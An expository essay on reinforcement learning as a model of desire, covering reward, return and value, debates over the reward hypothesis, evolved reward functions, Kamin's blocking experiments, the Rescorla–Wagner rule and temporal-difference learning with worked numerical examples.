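# Reinforcement learning as a model of desire: reward, value, dopamine and innate drives

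## The parts of a reward-learning agent and the brain regions compared with them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science that studies how an agent (an animal, robot or program) can learn which actions to take from the consequences of its actions. The agent receives these consequences as a number, called the reward, and learns to maximize the total reward over time. Many of the field's first ideas came from experiments on animal learning. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have used its mathematics to study animals, mainly to explain the activity of brain cells that release the chemical dopamine, and a few philosophers have used it to explain what a desire is.

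A hungry rat in a laboratory cage hears a tone, and a few seconds later a food pellet drops into a tray, whatever the rat does. After some repetitions, the rat goes to the tray as soon as it hears the tone. The experimenter then adds a lever that delivers a pellet shortly after it is pressed. The rat knocks the lever by chance while exploring, finds food, and in time presses the lever readily. Psychologists call learning about the tone Pavlovian conditioning, after the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, and learning to press the lever instrumental conditioning. Niv (2009), in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, treats Pavlovian conditioning as a problem of prediction and instrumental conditioning as a problem of choice.

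The rat is the agent, the system that observes, acts and learns. Its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step the agent is in some state, which consists of the parts of its situation that matter for what happens next. Here the state includes whether the tone is on, whether the lever is within reach and how long ago the rat last ate. The agent takes an action, such as pressing, sniffing or grooming. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number that may be positive, negative or zero, and enters a new state. The agent picks its actions by a rule called its policy, which can be fixed ("press whenever the lever is near") or partly random ("press nine times in ten, otherwise wander").

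The rat learns from the reward only how good its response was, not which response would have been better. It therefore has to try new responses, which takes time it could have spent on ones that already work.

Accounts of reinforcement learning differ on where the agent ends and the environment begins. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), puts everything the agent cannot change at will into the environment, including an animal's muscles and sense organs. The environment also includes whatever computes the reward, even though this happens inside the body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be free to change it. In Murphy's recent survey, also called *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with a goal. An engineer can use either definition, but the difference matters more when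 the agent is a rat, because hunger is a condition of the rat's own body that it cannot simply decide to end.

### Return and value

A reward covers one step only. To compare courses of action the agent needs a total, and the usual total counts later rewards for less. This is the return, G:

G = r1 + γr2 + γ²r3 + ...

Here r1 is the next reward, r2 is the one after it, and so on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1.

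Suppose that pressing the lever takes effort, which counts as a reward of −1, that the next step brings nothing, and that the third brings a pellet worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1. If the rat grooms itself instead, it gets 1 at once and nothing afterwards, a return of 1, so pressing is far better. With γ = 0.3, pressing returns −1 + 0.09 × 10 = −0.1 and grooming still returns 1, so grooming is better. Only the weight given to future rewards has changed. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward, and it becomes more farsighted as γ approaches 1.

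Mathematicians had a practical reason to discount future rewards, because a task with no end could otherwise produce an infinite total. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Niv notes that discounting also fits the way people and animals prefer earlier rewards to later ones, and that it is equivalent to assuming a constant chance at every step that the task will end.

The return at any step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the following step. Once the rat has pressed, for example, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the return before the press is again −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. An agent can therefore use its next prediction to correct its current one without waiting for the end, and temporal-difference learning is the rule for doing this.

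The rat cannot know the return in advance, because levers jam and pellets stick. Value is the return the agent can expect, averaged over the possible outcomes. If the pellet comes only four times in five, and nothing follows a failure, pressing has a value of 0.8 × 7.1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 5.48. This is the value of an action in a state. The state also has a value, which depends on the policy. Standing beside the lever is worth 5.48 for a rat that always presses, but 3.24 for one that presses half the time and grooms the other half.

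Something can have high value even when it brings no reward itself. The reward when the tone sounds is zero, but the tone's value is high because food follows. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas gives the example of making coffee. Drinking a cup may be rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it has value as a step toward the cup. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are predictions of reward and could not exist without it. Still, a reward-learning agent chooses its actions by value. It receives rewards directly, so most of its work is estimating values.

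### Three meanings of "reward"

The reward in the formula is a number, not the pellet or the pleasure of eating it, though everyday speech calls both of those rewards. Scientists use the word almost as loosely. The review *Reward processing differences in autism*, for example, allows it to mean either a pleasant experience or the things that tend to produce one.

In the everyday sense, a reward is something an animal seeks out and works to get, such as the pellet in the cage. Sutton and Barto acknowledge this sense but use r differently, likening it to a signal inside the brain that influences learning and decisions. Such a signal may follow the sight or taste of food, but a memory or a hallucination could also trigger it with no object present. Some outcomes, such as the taste of nourishing food or sexual contact, produce reward without any learning because of mechanisms that evolved in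 the nervous system. These are primary rewards, unlike money or the tone.

Pleasure is harder to keep separate from reward, because Sutton and Barto offer pleasure and pain as analogies for high and low reward. These are only analogies, since a chess program can learn from a reward of +1 for each win, and nothing in the mathematics implies that it enjoys winning. There are also reasons to treat pleasure separately in animals. In work that began in the late 1980s, the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed splitting reward into wanting, liking and learning. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, explains that Berridge and Robinson write "liking" in quotation marks for a basic pleasure reaction that may be unconscious, and liking without them for the feeling a person can report.

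Rats and human infants respond to sweet tastes with characteristic mouth movements. According to *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss*, a review of eating and obesity, these movements persist in decerebrate rats, whose forebrain has been surgically disconnected from the rest of the brain, and in anencephalic infants, who are born without most of the forebrain. So the reaction does not require the forebrain, which contains much of the machinery for learned choice. The movements do not show whether these rats or infants feel anything.

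### From the law of effect to an algorithm

The idea that consequences shape behaviour is much older than the algorithms. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by a simple act, such as turning a button, and watched them get faster at escaping. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) used such experiments to derive the law of effect. According to this law, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection, and both effects are stronger when the satisfaction or discomfort is greater.

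Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour rather than feeling. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep. His examples include food when hungry and sleep when tired, so his account included the condition of the body from the start. He also saw that what satisfies animals can differ from what is good for them, and named overeating and drunkenness as powerful satisfiers of human beings. He provisionally explained this by proposing that a neuron keeps the connections that favour its own life processes, and that what benefits neurons only roughly matches what benefits the whole animal. This was an attempt to explain what makes an outcome rewarding, which the law of effect takes for granted, but later biology did not build on it.

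Thorndike knew that delay hurts learning, and he asked his readers to imagine four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after the cat turns the button. The cat would learn the first box fastest and would almost certainly never learn the fourth. Discounting may explain part of this, but food in eight minutes may still be worth having to a hungry cat. The cat also does many other things in those eight minutes and cannot tell which of them opened the door. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named this the credit-assignment problem in 1961. The law of effect does not solve this problem well. It links a situation directly to a response and includes nothing like a prediction of what is to come, so in the model's terms it has a policy and a reward but no value.

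The idea of value came from engineering. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman and others worked out how to control a system over time by computing the best total reward obtainable from each of its states. Most of their methods involved no learning and required full knowledge of how the system behaves. Psychologists, meanwhile, continued to use the law of effect, which Clark Hull combined with a theory of bodily drives. The same idea appeared in computing as early as 1948, when Alan Turing sketched a machine that would make tentative choices permanent after a "pleasure" stimulus and cancel them after a "pain" stimulus.

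Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology as an undergraduate, and his thesis adviser Andrew Barto, a computer scientist, built the modern version. Their first model, in 1981, was of Pavlovian conditioning. By 1983 they and Charles Anderson had a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, with one component predicting value and another choosing actions. In 1989 Chris Watkins fully integrated this work with Bellman's. According to Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, the key assumption was that learning means building and updating an estimate of how good each state is, counting everything likely to follow from it.

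### The brain regions

The neurons that release dopamine lie mainly in two neighbouring clusters in the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra pars compacta. Each neuron's output fibre branches extensively and makes roughly 500,000 contacts with other neurons, which suits it to sending one signal to many places at once. The leading hypothesis is that short bursts and pauses in these neurons' firing signal an error in the prediction of reward, rather than the reward itself.

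Many of those fibres end in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that receives input from nearly all of the cerebral cortex. Its upper part helps select actions, so researchers compare it with the policy. The lower part, which contains the nucleus accumbens, helps attach good or bad value to what the animal senses. Dudhabhate and Costa report that the error-like pattern is clearest in the VTA neurons that project to this lower part, especially to the nucleus accumbens.

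The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, contributes to planning and to decisions that depend on working out consequences. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors and regulates things like energy, water and body temperature, and plays a large part in hunger and thirst.

No region on this list corresponds to r, the reward. Sutton and Barto think the brain is unlikely to contain a single master signal of that kind, and treat r as shorthand for the combined effect of many systems that assess sensations and states as good or bad. A programmer sets a chess program's reward at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, but nobody does this for a rat. Haas discusses what the psychologists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield call the paradox of reward, which is that the outside world supplies no reward signal and animals have no special sense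 organ for receiving one. The taste of an apple is an observation like any other until something in the animal turns it into a reward.

Philosophers who draw on reinforcement learning disagree about whether desire corresponds to reward, to value or to something else. A rat that presses a lever for food seems to want the food, but whether it also wants to press the lever, as a person might want to grind coffee beans, depends on which view is right. Reinforcement learning explains how an agent comes to pursue reward, but not what determines the reward or whether pursuing it is the same as desiring something.

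## The reward signal: what it says and what it cannot say

Modeling desire with reinforcement learning assumes that one number per step can capture whatever an agent wants. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is "well thought of" as maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". A scalar is a single number, and the cumulative sum, discounted or not, is called the return.

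In 2021 Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup went further than the reward hypothesis, which is only about how to describe goals, and claimed that "reward is enough". They proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximization of reward, so that pursuing reward would be sufficient to produce them. Someone could agree that a reward can describe the goal of writing good poetry and still doubt that any agent would learn to write it from reward alone. Silver and his co-authors also argued that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to them, disputes that one number suffices.

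### When a reward can represent a goal

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what conditions a goal must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold, but neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between outcomes. An outcome is either a history (a record of everything the agent observed and did) or a gamble between histories. A reward function represents the goal if ranking policies by expected return gives the same order as the preferences do.

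The hypothesis would be true but empty if "goal" were defined as just one fixed way of behaving. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a programmer could then give +1 for every action that fits the behaviour and −1 for every other action. Even a rat that walked in circles all day would be maximizing a reward. Preferences contain more information because they also cover what the agent would choose if its options changed.

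Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward function can represent a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

Completeness means that, given any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies it, but a judge who cannot rank justice against mercy, and does not find them equally good either, violates it.

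Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate and chocolate to apples violates it, and no three numbers can represent those preferences, because the number for apples would have to be larger than itself.

Independence means that a part two gambles share should not affect which one a person prefers. Suppose two coins have the same chance of landing heads. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that break this rule. Many people would take a guaranteed million over a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they would also take a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance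 of one million. The second choice differs from the first only in that both options now give nothing in place of an 89% chance of a million, so the preference should stay the same.

A goal with a fixed limit also violates independence. Suppose a rat wants as much food as possible while keeping its chance of an electric shock at 10% or less. A safe patch offers one pellet and no shocks, and a rich patch offers ten pellets with a 20% chance of a shock. The rat prefers the safe patch because the rich one exceeds its limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the rat goes out or stays in its nest, where it gets no food and no shocks. Choosing the rich patch gives it an average of five pellets and a 10% chance of a shock, which is within the limit. Choosing the safe patch gives it an average of half a pellet. The rat now prefers the rich patch, although neither patch has changed. Bowling and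 colleagues show the same kind of reversal in a small decision problem.

Such a goal can also make random behaviour optimal. This rat does best by visiting each patch half the time, which brings 5.5 pellets on average at exactly 10% risk. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues from this that no single reward can represent certain survival goals, because under any reward function at least one non-random policy does as well as any other policy.

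Continuity means that if an agent prefers ten pellets to one, and one pellet to death, then some gamble between ten pellets and death must be exactly as good to it as one pellet for certain. An agent that puts safety before everything else violates continuity, because it refuses the gamble however small the chance of death. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that such an "infinitely bad" outcome calls for two numbers instead of one. The agent first compares its chances of staying safe, and considers food only to break a tie. An engineer might well want a machine to work this way, but an animal that leaves its shelter to feed does not work this way, since every trip carries some risk of death.

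The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, was introduced by Bowling and colleagues. Putting the same event before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them by some factor γ, but may not reverse it. A diner who wants variety breaks this axiom, because she prefers fish after soup but soup after fish, and no factor between 0 and 1 can produce both preferences. The usual remedy is to include the last course in the state, so that the reward for soup can depend on what she has just eaten.

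Without the fifth axiom, the other four still guarantee a reward of a sort. One could define the reward at each step as the amount by which that step improves the whole history, but the agent might have to remember its entire past to compute it. With all five, the reward depends only on the latest step, and the worth u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

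This is the usual relation between one return and the next, except that the discount factor can differ from step to step.

### Why some preferences need a second number

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved that a plain sum of rewards cannot represent all preferences in which the past never changes which of two futures is better. In general, each step needs two numbers, a reward and a variable discount that multiplies everything after it.

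Suppose someone chooses a snack and then a dinner. Sweets are worth 2 and a plain cracker is worth 1, but sweets spoil the appetite and multiply the value of the dinner by 0.1. A good dinner is worth 10 and an ordinary one 5. The good dinner is the better choice after either snack, so the snack does not affect how the dinners rank. But taking the higher-valued option at each step, sweets and then the good dinner, gives a total of only 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while the cracker and an ordinary dinner give 1 + 5 = 6.

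A plain sum cannot produce this result. If sweets add more than the cracker and the good dinner adds more than the ordinary one, then sweets and the good dinner must have the higher total, here 12 to 6. A constant discount does not change the order, because it reduces the value of both dinners by the same factor.

Bowling and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the discount vary, so their version of the hypothesis uses a second number besides the reward. A stricter version, in which the agent only adds up rewards, covers fewer goals. A plain sum also works if the state records the snack and the good dinner earns a reward of only 1 after sweets. Much of the dispute over what rewards can express therefore depends on how much the state includes, and an animal's state presumably includes its appetite.

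### What the numbers mean

Doubling every reward changes no preferences. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. They compare rewards to the words and grammar of a language, and the preferences that rewards stand for to their meaning. Rewards therefore cannot show which of two rats wants a pellet more. A model that gives one rat 10 for a pellet and the other 20 may predict identical behaviour from both, if all the second rat's other rewards are also twice the first's.

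Abel and Ho also note that Bowling and colleagues' way of connecting rewards to preferences is one of several. In that account, preferring one policy to another means preferring its results from some point onward, even if the ranking alternates for a long time before then. Someone who also cares about the early results might define preference differently.

People often break the axioms, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented. Bowling and colleagues reply that the axioms apply to goals, not to how well anyone pursues them. That is a good reply for an engineer choosing a goal for a machine, but it is less useful to someone trying to infer an animal's desires from its behaviour, because an animal that breaks an axiom may have made a mistake or may have a desire that no reward function can represent.

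### Goods that cannot be compared

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang to object that completeness excludes some familiar human goals. Happiness and justice may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A walk on the beach and a breakfast may be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. Chang observes that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. A reward function puts everything on one scale, so a programmer who writes one assumes, perhaps without noticing, that all goods are comparable.

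Defenders of the hypothesis have a good answer about the missing unit, because von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to construct one from choices instead of assuming it. If someone would give up breakfast for a 60% chance of the walk but no smaller chance, and having neither counts as zero, then the walk is worth 1/0.6, or about 1.7 breakfasts. Defenders can also put Chang's "respects" into the state. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* grants that a single reward can combine many drives in this way, even when their relative importance changes with circumstances.

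Incomparable goods are harder to represent with a reward function, because people can pick an option without preferring it. Someone torn between two careers will often remain torn after one of them offers slightly more money. If she had been indifferent, the extra money would have made her prefer that career. A defender of reward functions can reply that an agent has only one body, so it has to choose, and its choice reveals a ranking, but a function that predicts which career she picks could still misdescribe what she wants.

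Abel and colleagues want researchers to know what a reward function leaves out and to consider other ways of describing goals, but they do not propose abandoning rewards. Their objection seems stronger for human ideals than for a rat's choice between food and water, since the rat regularly gives up some of one for the other.

### Where the reward comes from

Sutton's hypothesis refers to a "received" signal, which suggests that something outside the agent supplies it. In an animal, the source is still inside the body, as Sutton and Barto's boundary between agent and environment implies. Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) therefore calls the usual diagram, in which rewards come from the outside world, seriously misleading for animals. The paper divides the environment into an external part, the world around the animal, and an internal part, which includes the source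 of the rewards and the animal's other bodily systems.

On this view, the agent is only the part of the animal that learns and decides, and it receives rewards from other parts of the same body. *The Evaluative Mind* (Haas, 2023) leaves open how an animal turns its sensations into rewards, but bodily need is one obvious influence.

If all of an animal's rewards come from inside it, then working for a reward and doing something for its own sake cannot differ in whether the reward comes from inside or outside. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without a food reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the puzzle's appeal depended partly on the puzzle itself, which was outside the monkey. How rewarding food is depends partly on how full the animal is, which is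 an internal state. They also cite evidence that curiosity does not develop from hunger or thirst through learning. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to associate exploring with food, and exploration keeps its appeal without further pairing with food, whereas an ordinary learned reward loses its appeal unless the original reward keeps following it.

### Evolution as the designer

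Evolution, rather than a programmer, determined which things an animal finds rewarding without learning. Singh and colleagues turned this into a mathematical question, the optimal reward problem. They start with a particular kind of learning agent, a range of environments it might be born into, and a measure of fitness, F, that scores its whole life. The agent never observes F. It learns from a reward function r, and its life produces a history h. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness:

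r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

Here E is the average over environments and over chance events within each life. The obvious candidate for r* is a reward each time fitness goes up. The optimal reward is by definition at least as good as this one, and Singh and colleagues looked for cases in which it is better.

In one simulation, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved its hunger for a single step, and each step without hunger added one to its fitness. Water added nothing. But the agent could not eat while it was thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at every step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Agents then lived for 75,000 steps with each reward function, in worlds with the food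 and water in different corners. The best reward function was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row had the most influence. That row penalizes thirst by 0.04 per step, even though thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered. With some reward functions, the agents were thirsty far less often but ate too little.

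An agent rewarded only for eating could still have learned that water is a step toward food, but it would have taken longer. Singh and colleagues explain that a reward based on fitness alone would lead to the fittest behaviour, given enough time, a stable world and a suitable learning method. Rewarding something else helps because real agents have limits, such as a short lifetime in which to learn.

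A second simulation shows how large the effect can be. A bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it could see only when it was on the same square. It had no memory of where it had already looked and tended to expect worms where it had found them before. With a reward only for eating, it got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function made up for the bird's poor memory by rewarding something like curiosity. It gave a little weight to eating and far more to actions the bird had not taken recently. With this reward, the bird ate 408.7 worms.

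Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested this explanation in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) by letting the bird see the worm while limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. The extra reward for novelty helped birds that could plan only a few steps. Once a bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, rewarding only eating worked just as well. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels have argued similarly that people would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants if they understood the world perfectly, but that with imperfect understanding they do better by also wanting food and sex.

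In these simulations, the researchers chose what a reward function could depend on and then searched the possibilities systematically, whereas evolution finds good rewards through mutation, birth and death. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation closer to that process. In it, too much food stopped rewards from evolving, while scarcer food that occasionally moved around led to smaller rewards for movement. The reward for a less important food was also less stable than the reward for normal food.

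If animals' rewards evolved as imperfect guides to fitness, those rewards can mislead them in new surroundings. This may help explain Thorndike's observation that overeating and drunkenness satisfy people despite harming them.

Evolution can build in only what stays the same from one life to the next. In the simulation with food and water, every agent needed to drink, so a penalty for thirst was useful in every world. The water's location varied, so each agent had to learn the way to it from experience.

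## Estimating value: how a state comes to predict reward

To find its way to water, an animal has to estimate the value of the sights, sounds and places that lead there. In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin found that rats could repeatedly experience a cue and an outcome together and learn almost nothing from the pairing. Early researchers had assumed that a tone would come to predict food if the two occurred close together often enough.

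### Kamin's blocking experiment

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, described experiments on hungry rats that pressed a bar for food. Now and then a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second electric shock, whatever the rat did. A rat that expects a shock presses less. Kamin therefore counted the presses during the signal and divided them by the total for the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means that the signal made no difference, and a ratio near 0 means that the rat almost stopped pressing. At the end he turned on the light alone:

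| First stage | Second stage | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | Noise and light, weak shock, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise, weak shock, 16 trials | Noise and light, weak shock, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| Noise, weak shock, 24 trials | None | 0.44 |
| Noise, weak shock, 16 trials | Noise and light, strong shock, 8 trials | 0.14 |
| Noise, strong shock, 8 trials | Noise and light, strong shock, 8 trials | 0.36 |

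Rats that experienced the noise and light together from the start came to fear the light, but rats that already expected a shock from the noise did not. Both groups had seen the light come before a shock eight times, yet the second group reacted to it almost exactly like rats that had never seen it before the test. Kamin called this effect blocking.

Kamin first suspected that the noise held the rats' attention and kept them from noticing the light. But when the light first joined the noise, the median ratio among 153 rats rose from 0.02 to 0.15, so they had noticed it. He then raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when he added the light, which gave the light something new to predict. These rats did learn to fear the light. A strong shock throughout did not have the same effect, so the learning depended on the change. Kamin proposed that an outcome produces learning only if it surprises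 the animal. His colleague H. M. Jenkins got very similar results with pigeons working for food, so blocking is not limited to fear.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned surprise into a number. In their model every cue has a strength, V, which is roughly how much of the outcome the animal expects from it. The animal adds up the strengths of all the cues present, compares the total with what it actually gets, and corrects each cue by a fraction of the difference:

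new V(cue) = old V(cue) + α × (r − total V of all cues present)

Here r is the worth of the outcome and α (alpha) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The examples below use α = 0.5.

Suppose cue A already predicts a reward of 1, so V(A) = 1, and the experimenter adds a new cue X, with V(X) = 0. If the reward is still 1, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and X gains nothing however often the trial repeats. Without the earlier training, both cues would have started at 0, the error would have been 1, and X would have gained 0.5 on the first trial. If the reward instead doubles to 2 when X is added to the trained cue A, the error is 2 − (1 + 0) = 1 and X also gains 0.5, an effect psychologists call unblocking.

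The rule also works when an expected outcome does not occur. In another of Kamin's experiments, the noise alone had always led to a shock, but the noise and light together led to none. In the model, the error on the first trial without shock is 0 − 1 = −1, so A falls to 0.5 and X to −0.5. Their total is now 0, so learning stops with A still at 0.5. If A had appeared alone without the outcome, it would have kept falling to 0. As the model predicts, after eight trials of noise and light without shock, Kamin's rats still feared the noise alone (0.17) more than rats that had had as many trials of the noise alone without shock (0.33).

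The Rescorla-Wagner model predicted, to psychologists' surprise, that cues can lose strength even when a reward follows them on every trial. Suppose that an animal learns about two cues separately, until each predicts a reward of 1, and then meets both together with a reward of 1. Together the cues predict 2, so the error is −1 and both lose strength. Niv counts this effect, called overexpectation, among those that the model predicted before anyone knew of them. The rule also spread beyond animal learning. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes its use in research on how people learn categories and judge correlations, and on the colours people see after staring at a pattern.

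The rule does not explain everything about conditioning. In one of Kamin's experiments, rats that had a single trial with the noise and light together later learned to fear the light as quickly as rats that had eight such trials, and both groups learned faster than rats that had none. So the rats learned a little about the light on the first trial and nothing detectable afterwards. The rule doesn't account for this difference, because it gives an error close to zero on all eight trials. It also doesn't explain latent inhibition, in which animals take longer to learn about a cue they have often met with no outcome. During that early exposure V and r are both 0, so the error is 0 and the exposure should have no effect on later learning.

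In a third case, which *Statistical Models of Conditioning* calls puzzling, a light first predicted two rewards a few seconds apart. The experimenter then added a tone and dropped the second reward. Under the rule, the tone should come to predict less reward, but animals learn to expect reward from it. Simply adding the cues' predictions together cannot produce this result, and some theorists have concluded that animals give certain cues more weight than others.

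Niv considers the Rescorla–Wagner rule's most important gaps to be that it ignores time and cannot explain second-order conditioning. The rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it makes no difference whether a cue comes with the food, just before it or long before it. In second-order conditioning, an animal learns that a tone predicts food, then that a light predicts the tone, and it begins to respond to the light although food has never followed it. People learn the worth of money in a similar way. The Rescorla–Wagner rule instead predicts that the light will become a sign that food will not come. On a trial with the light, the tone and no food, the error is 0 − 1 = −1, and the light's value ends up at −0.5.

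### From the Bellman equation to the TD error

Rescorla and Wagner's animal predicts only the outcome of the current trial. In the 1980s Sutton and Barto proposed that it predicts the return instead. Each return is the next reward plus γ times the return that follows, and averaging this over everything that might happen gives the Bellman equation:

V(now) = average of [r + γ × V(next)]

V(now) is the value of the present state, r is the reward on leaving it, and V(next) is the value of the next state. The average covers all the rewards and next states possible under the agent's policy.

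If the agent's estimates are correct, the two sides are equal in every state. If the estimates are wrong, the sides differ somewhere, and the difference shows which way to correct them. But an agent can calculate the average only if it knows how likely each reward and each next state is, and an animal in a new place does not know this. Temporal-difference (TD) learning replaces the average with whatever happened this time. The difference between the two sides is then the TD error, written δ (delta):

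δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

The agent corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error:

new V(now) = old V(now) + α × δ

The error is positive when things turn out better than the agent predicted and negative when they turn out worse. If γ is 0 and there is only one cue, the update is the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

The reward from a single experience can differ from the average, but these errors cancel out over time. Suppose food worth 1 follows a tone four times in five, so the tone's correct value is 0.8. Even an agent that has learned this value makes an error of 0.2 when the food comes and −0.8 when it does not. These errors average to zero (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0), so the estimate fluctuates around 0.8. If the agent gradually lowers its learning rate and keeps returning to every state, its estimates settle on the correct values.

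### A worked example

Suppose a cue lasts one step, a silent delay lasts another, and then food worth 1 arrives and the trial ends. Let the learning rate α be 0.5 and the discount factor γ be 0.9, with all values starting at 0. Cues come rarely and unpredictably, so the value of the time between trials stays at about 0.

On trial 1 there is no error until the food arrives. The error is then 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the delay rises to 0.5. The cue gains nothing, because the delay was still worth 0 when the agent passed from the cue into it. On trial 2 the delay is worth 0.5, so the error on entering it is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the cue rises to 0.225. The table gives the errors during each trial and the values at the end of it:

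| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the delay begins | Error when the food arrives | Value of the cue | Value of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.405 | 0.338 | 0.125 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The error at the food halves on every trial. An error at the cue appears on trial 3 and grows, and it never goes away because nothing earlier predicts the cue. After long training, the food still brings a reward of 1, but it no longer causes any error or learning.

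If the experimenter now withholds the food, the error at the moment it was due is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. This immediately lowers the value of the delay to 0.5, but the value of the cue stays at 0.9 until the next trial, when it falls to 0.675 because the cue now leads to a delay that is worth less. Some dopamine neurons show much the same pattern in their bursts and pauses as the errors do, which is why neuroscientists became interested in the rule.

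The same arithmetic produces second-order conditioning. Suppose a light now comes one step before the fully trained cue, and the food no longer comes. On the first trial the light leads to a cue worth 0.9, so the error is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the light's value rises to 0.405. It reaches 0.608 on the second trial, stays there on the third and drops to 0.506 on the fourth, because the cue has been losing value. Animals' responses to such a light also grow at first, but then fade unless the experimenter brings the food back from time to time.

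Sutton and Barto showed in simulations that an early version of the TD model reproduces both blocking and second-order conditioning. The model also made a new prediction, that an added cue should not be blocked if it starts before the trained one. The trained cue's arrival is then a sudden, unpredicted improvement, and the earlier cue gets the credit. While both cues are on, their values add up to more than the reward, as in overexpectation, so the trained cue should gradually lose value. In 1987 E. James Kehoe, Bernard Schreurs and Peter Graham confirmed this in rabbits by measuring the movement of the inner eyelid. Their result is stronger evidence for the model than blocking, which its designers already knew about.

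### Learning a guess from a guess

In the worked example, the agent raised its estimate for the cue because its estimate for the delay had risen. Using one estimate to correct another is known as bootstrapping. The alternative, the Monte Carlo method, is to wait until the trial is over, add up the actual return and move the estimate toward it.

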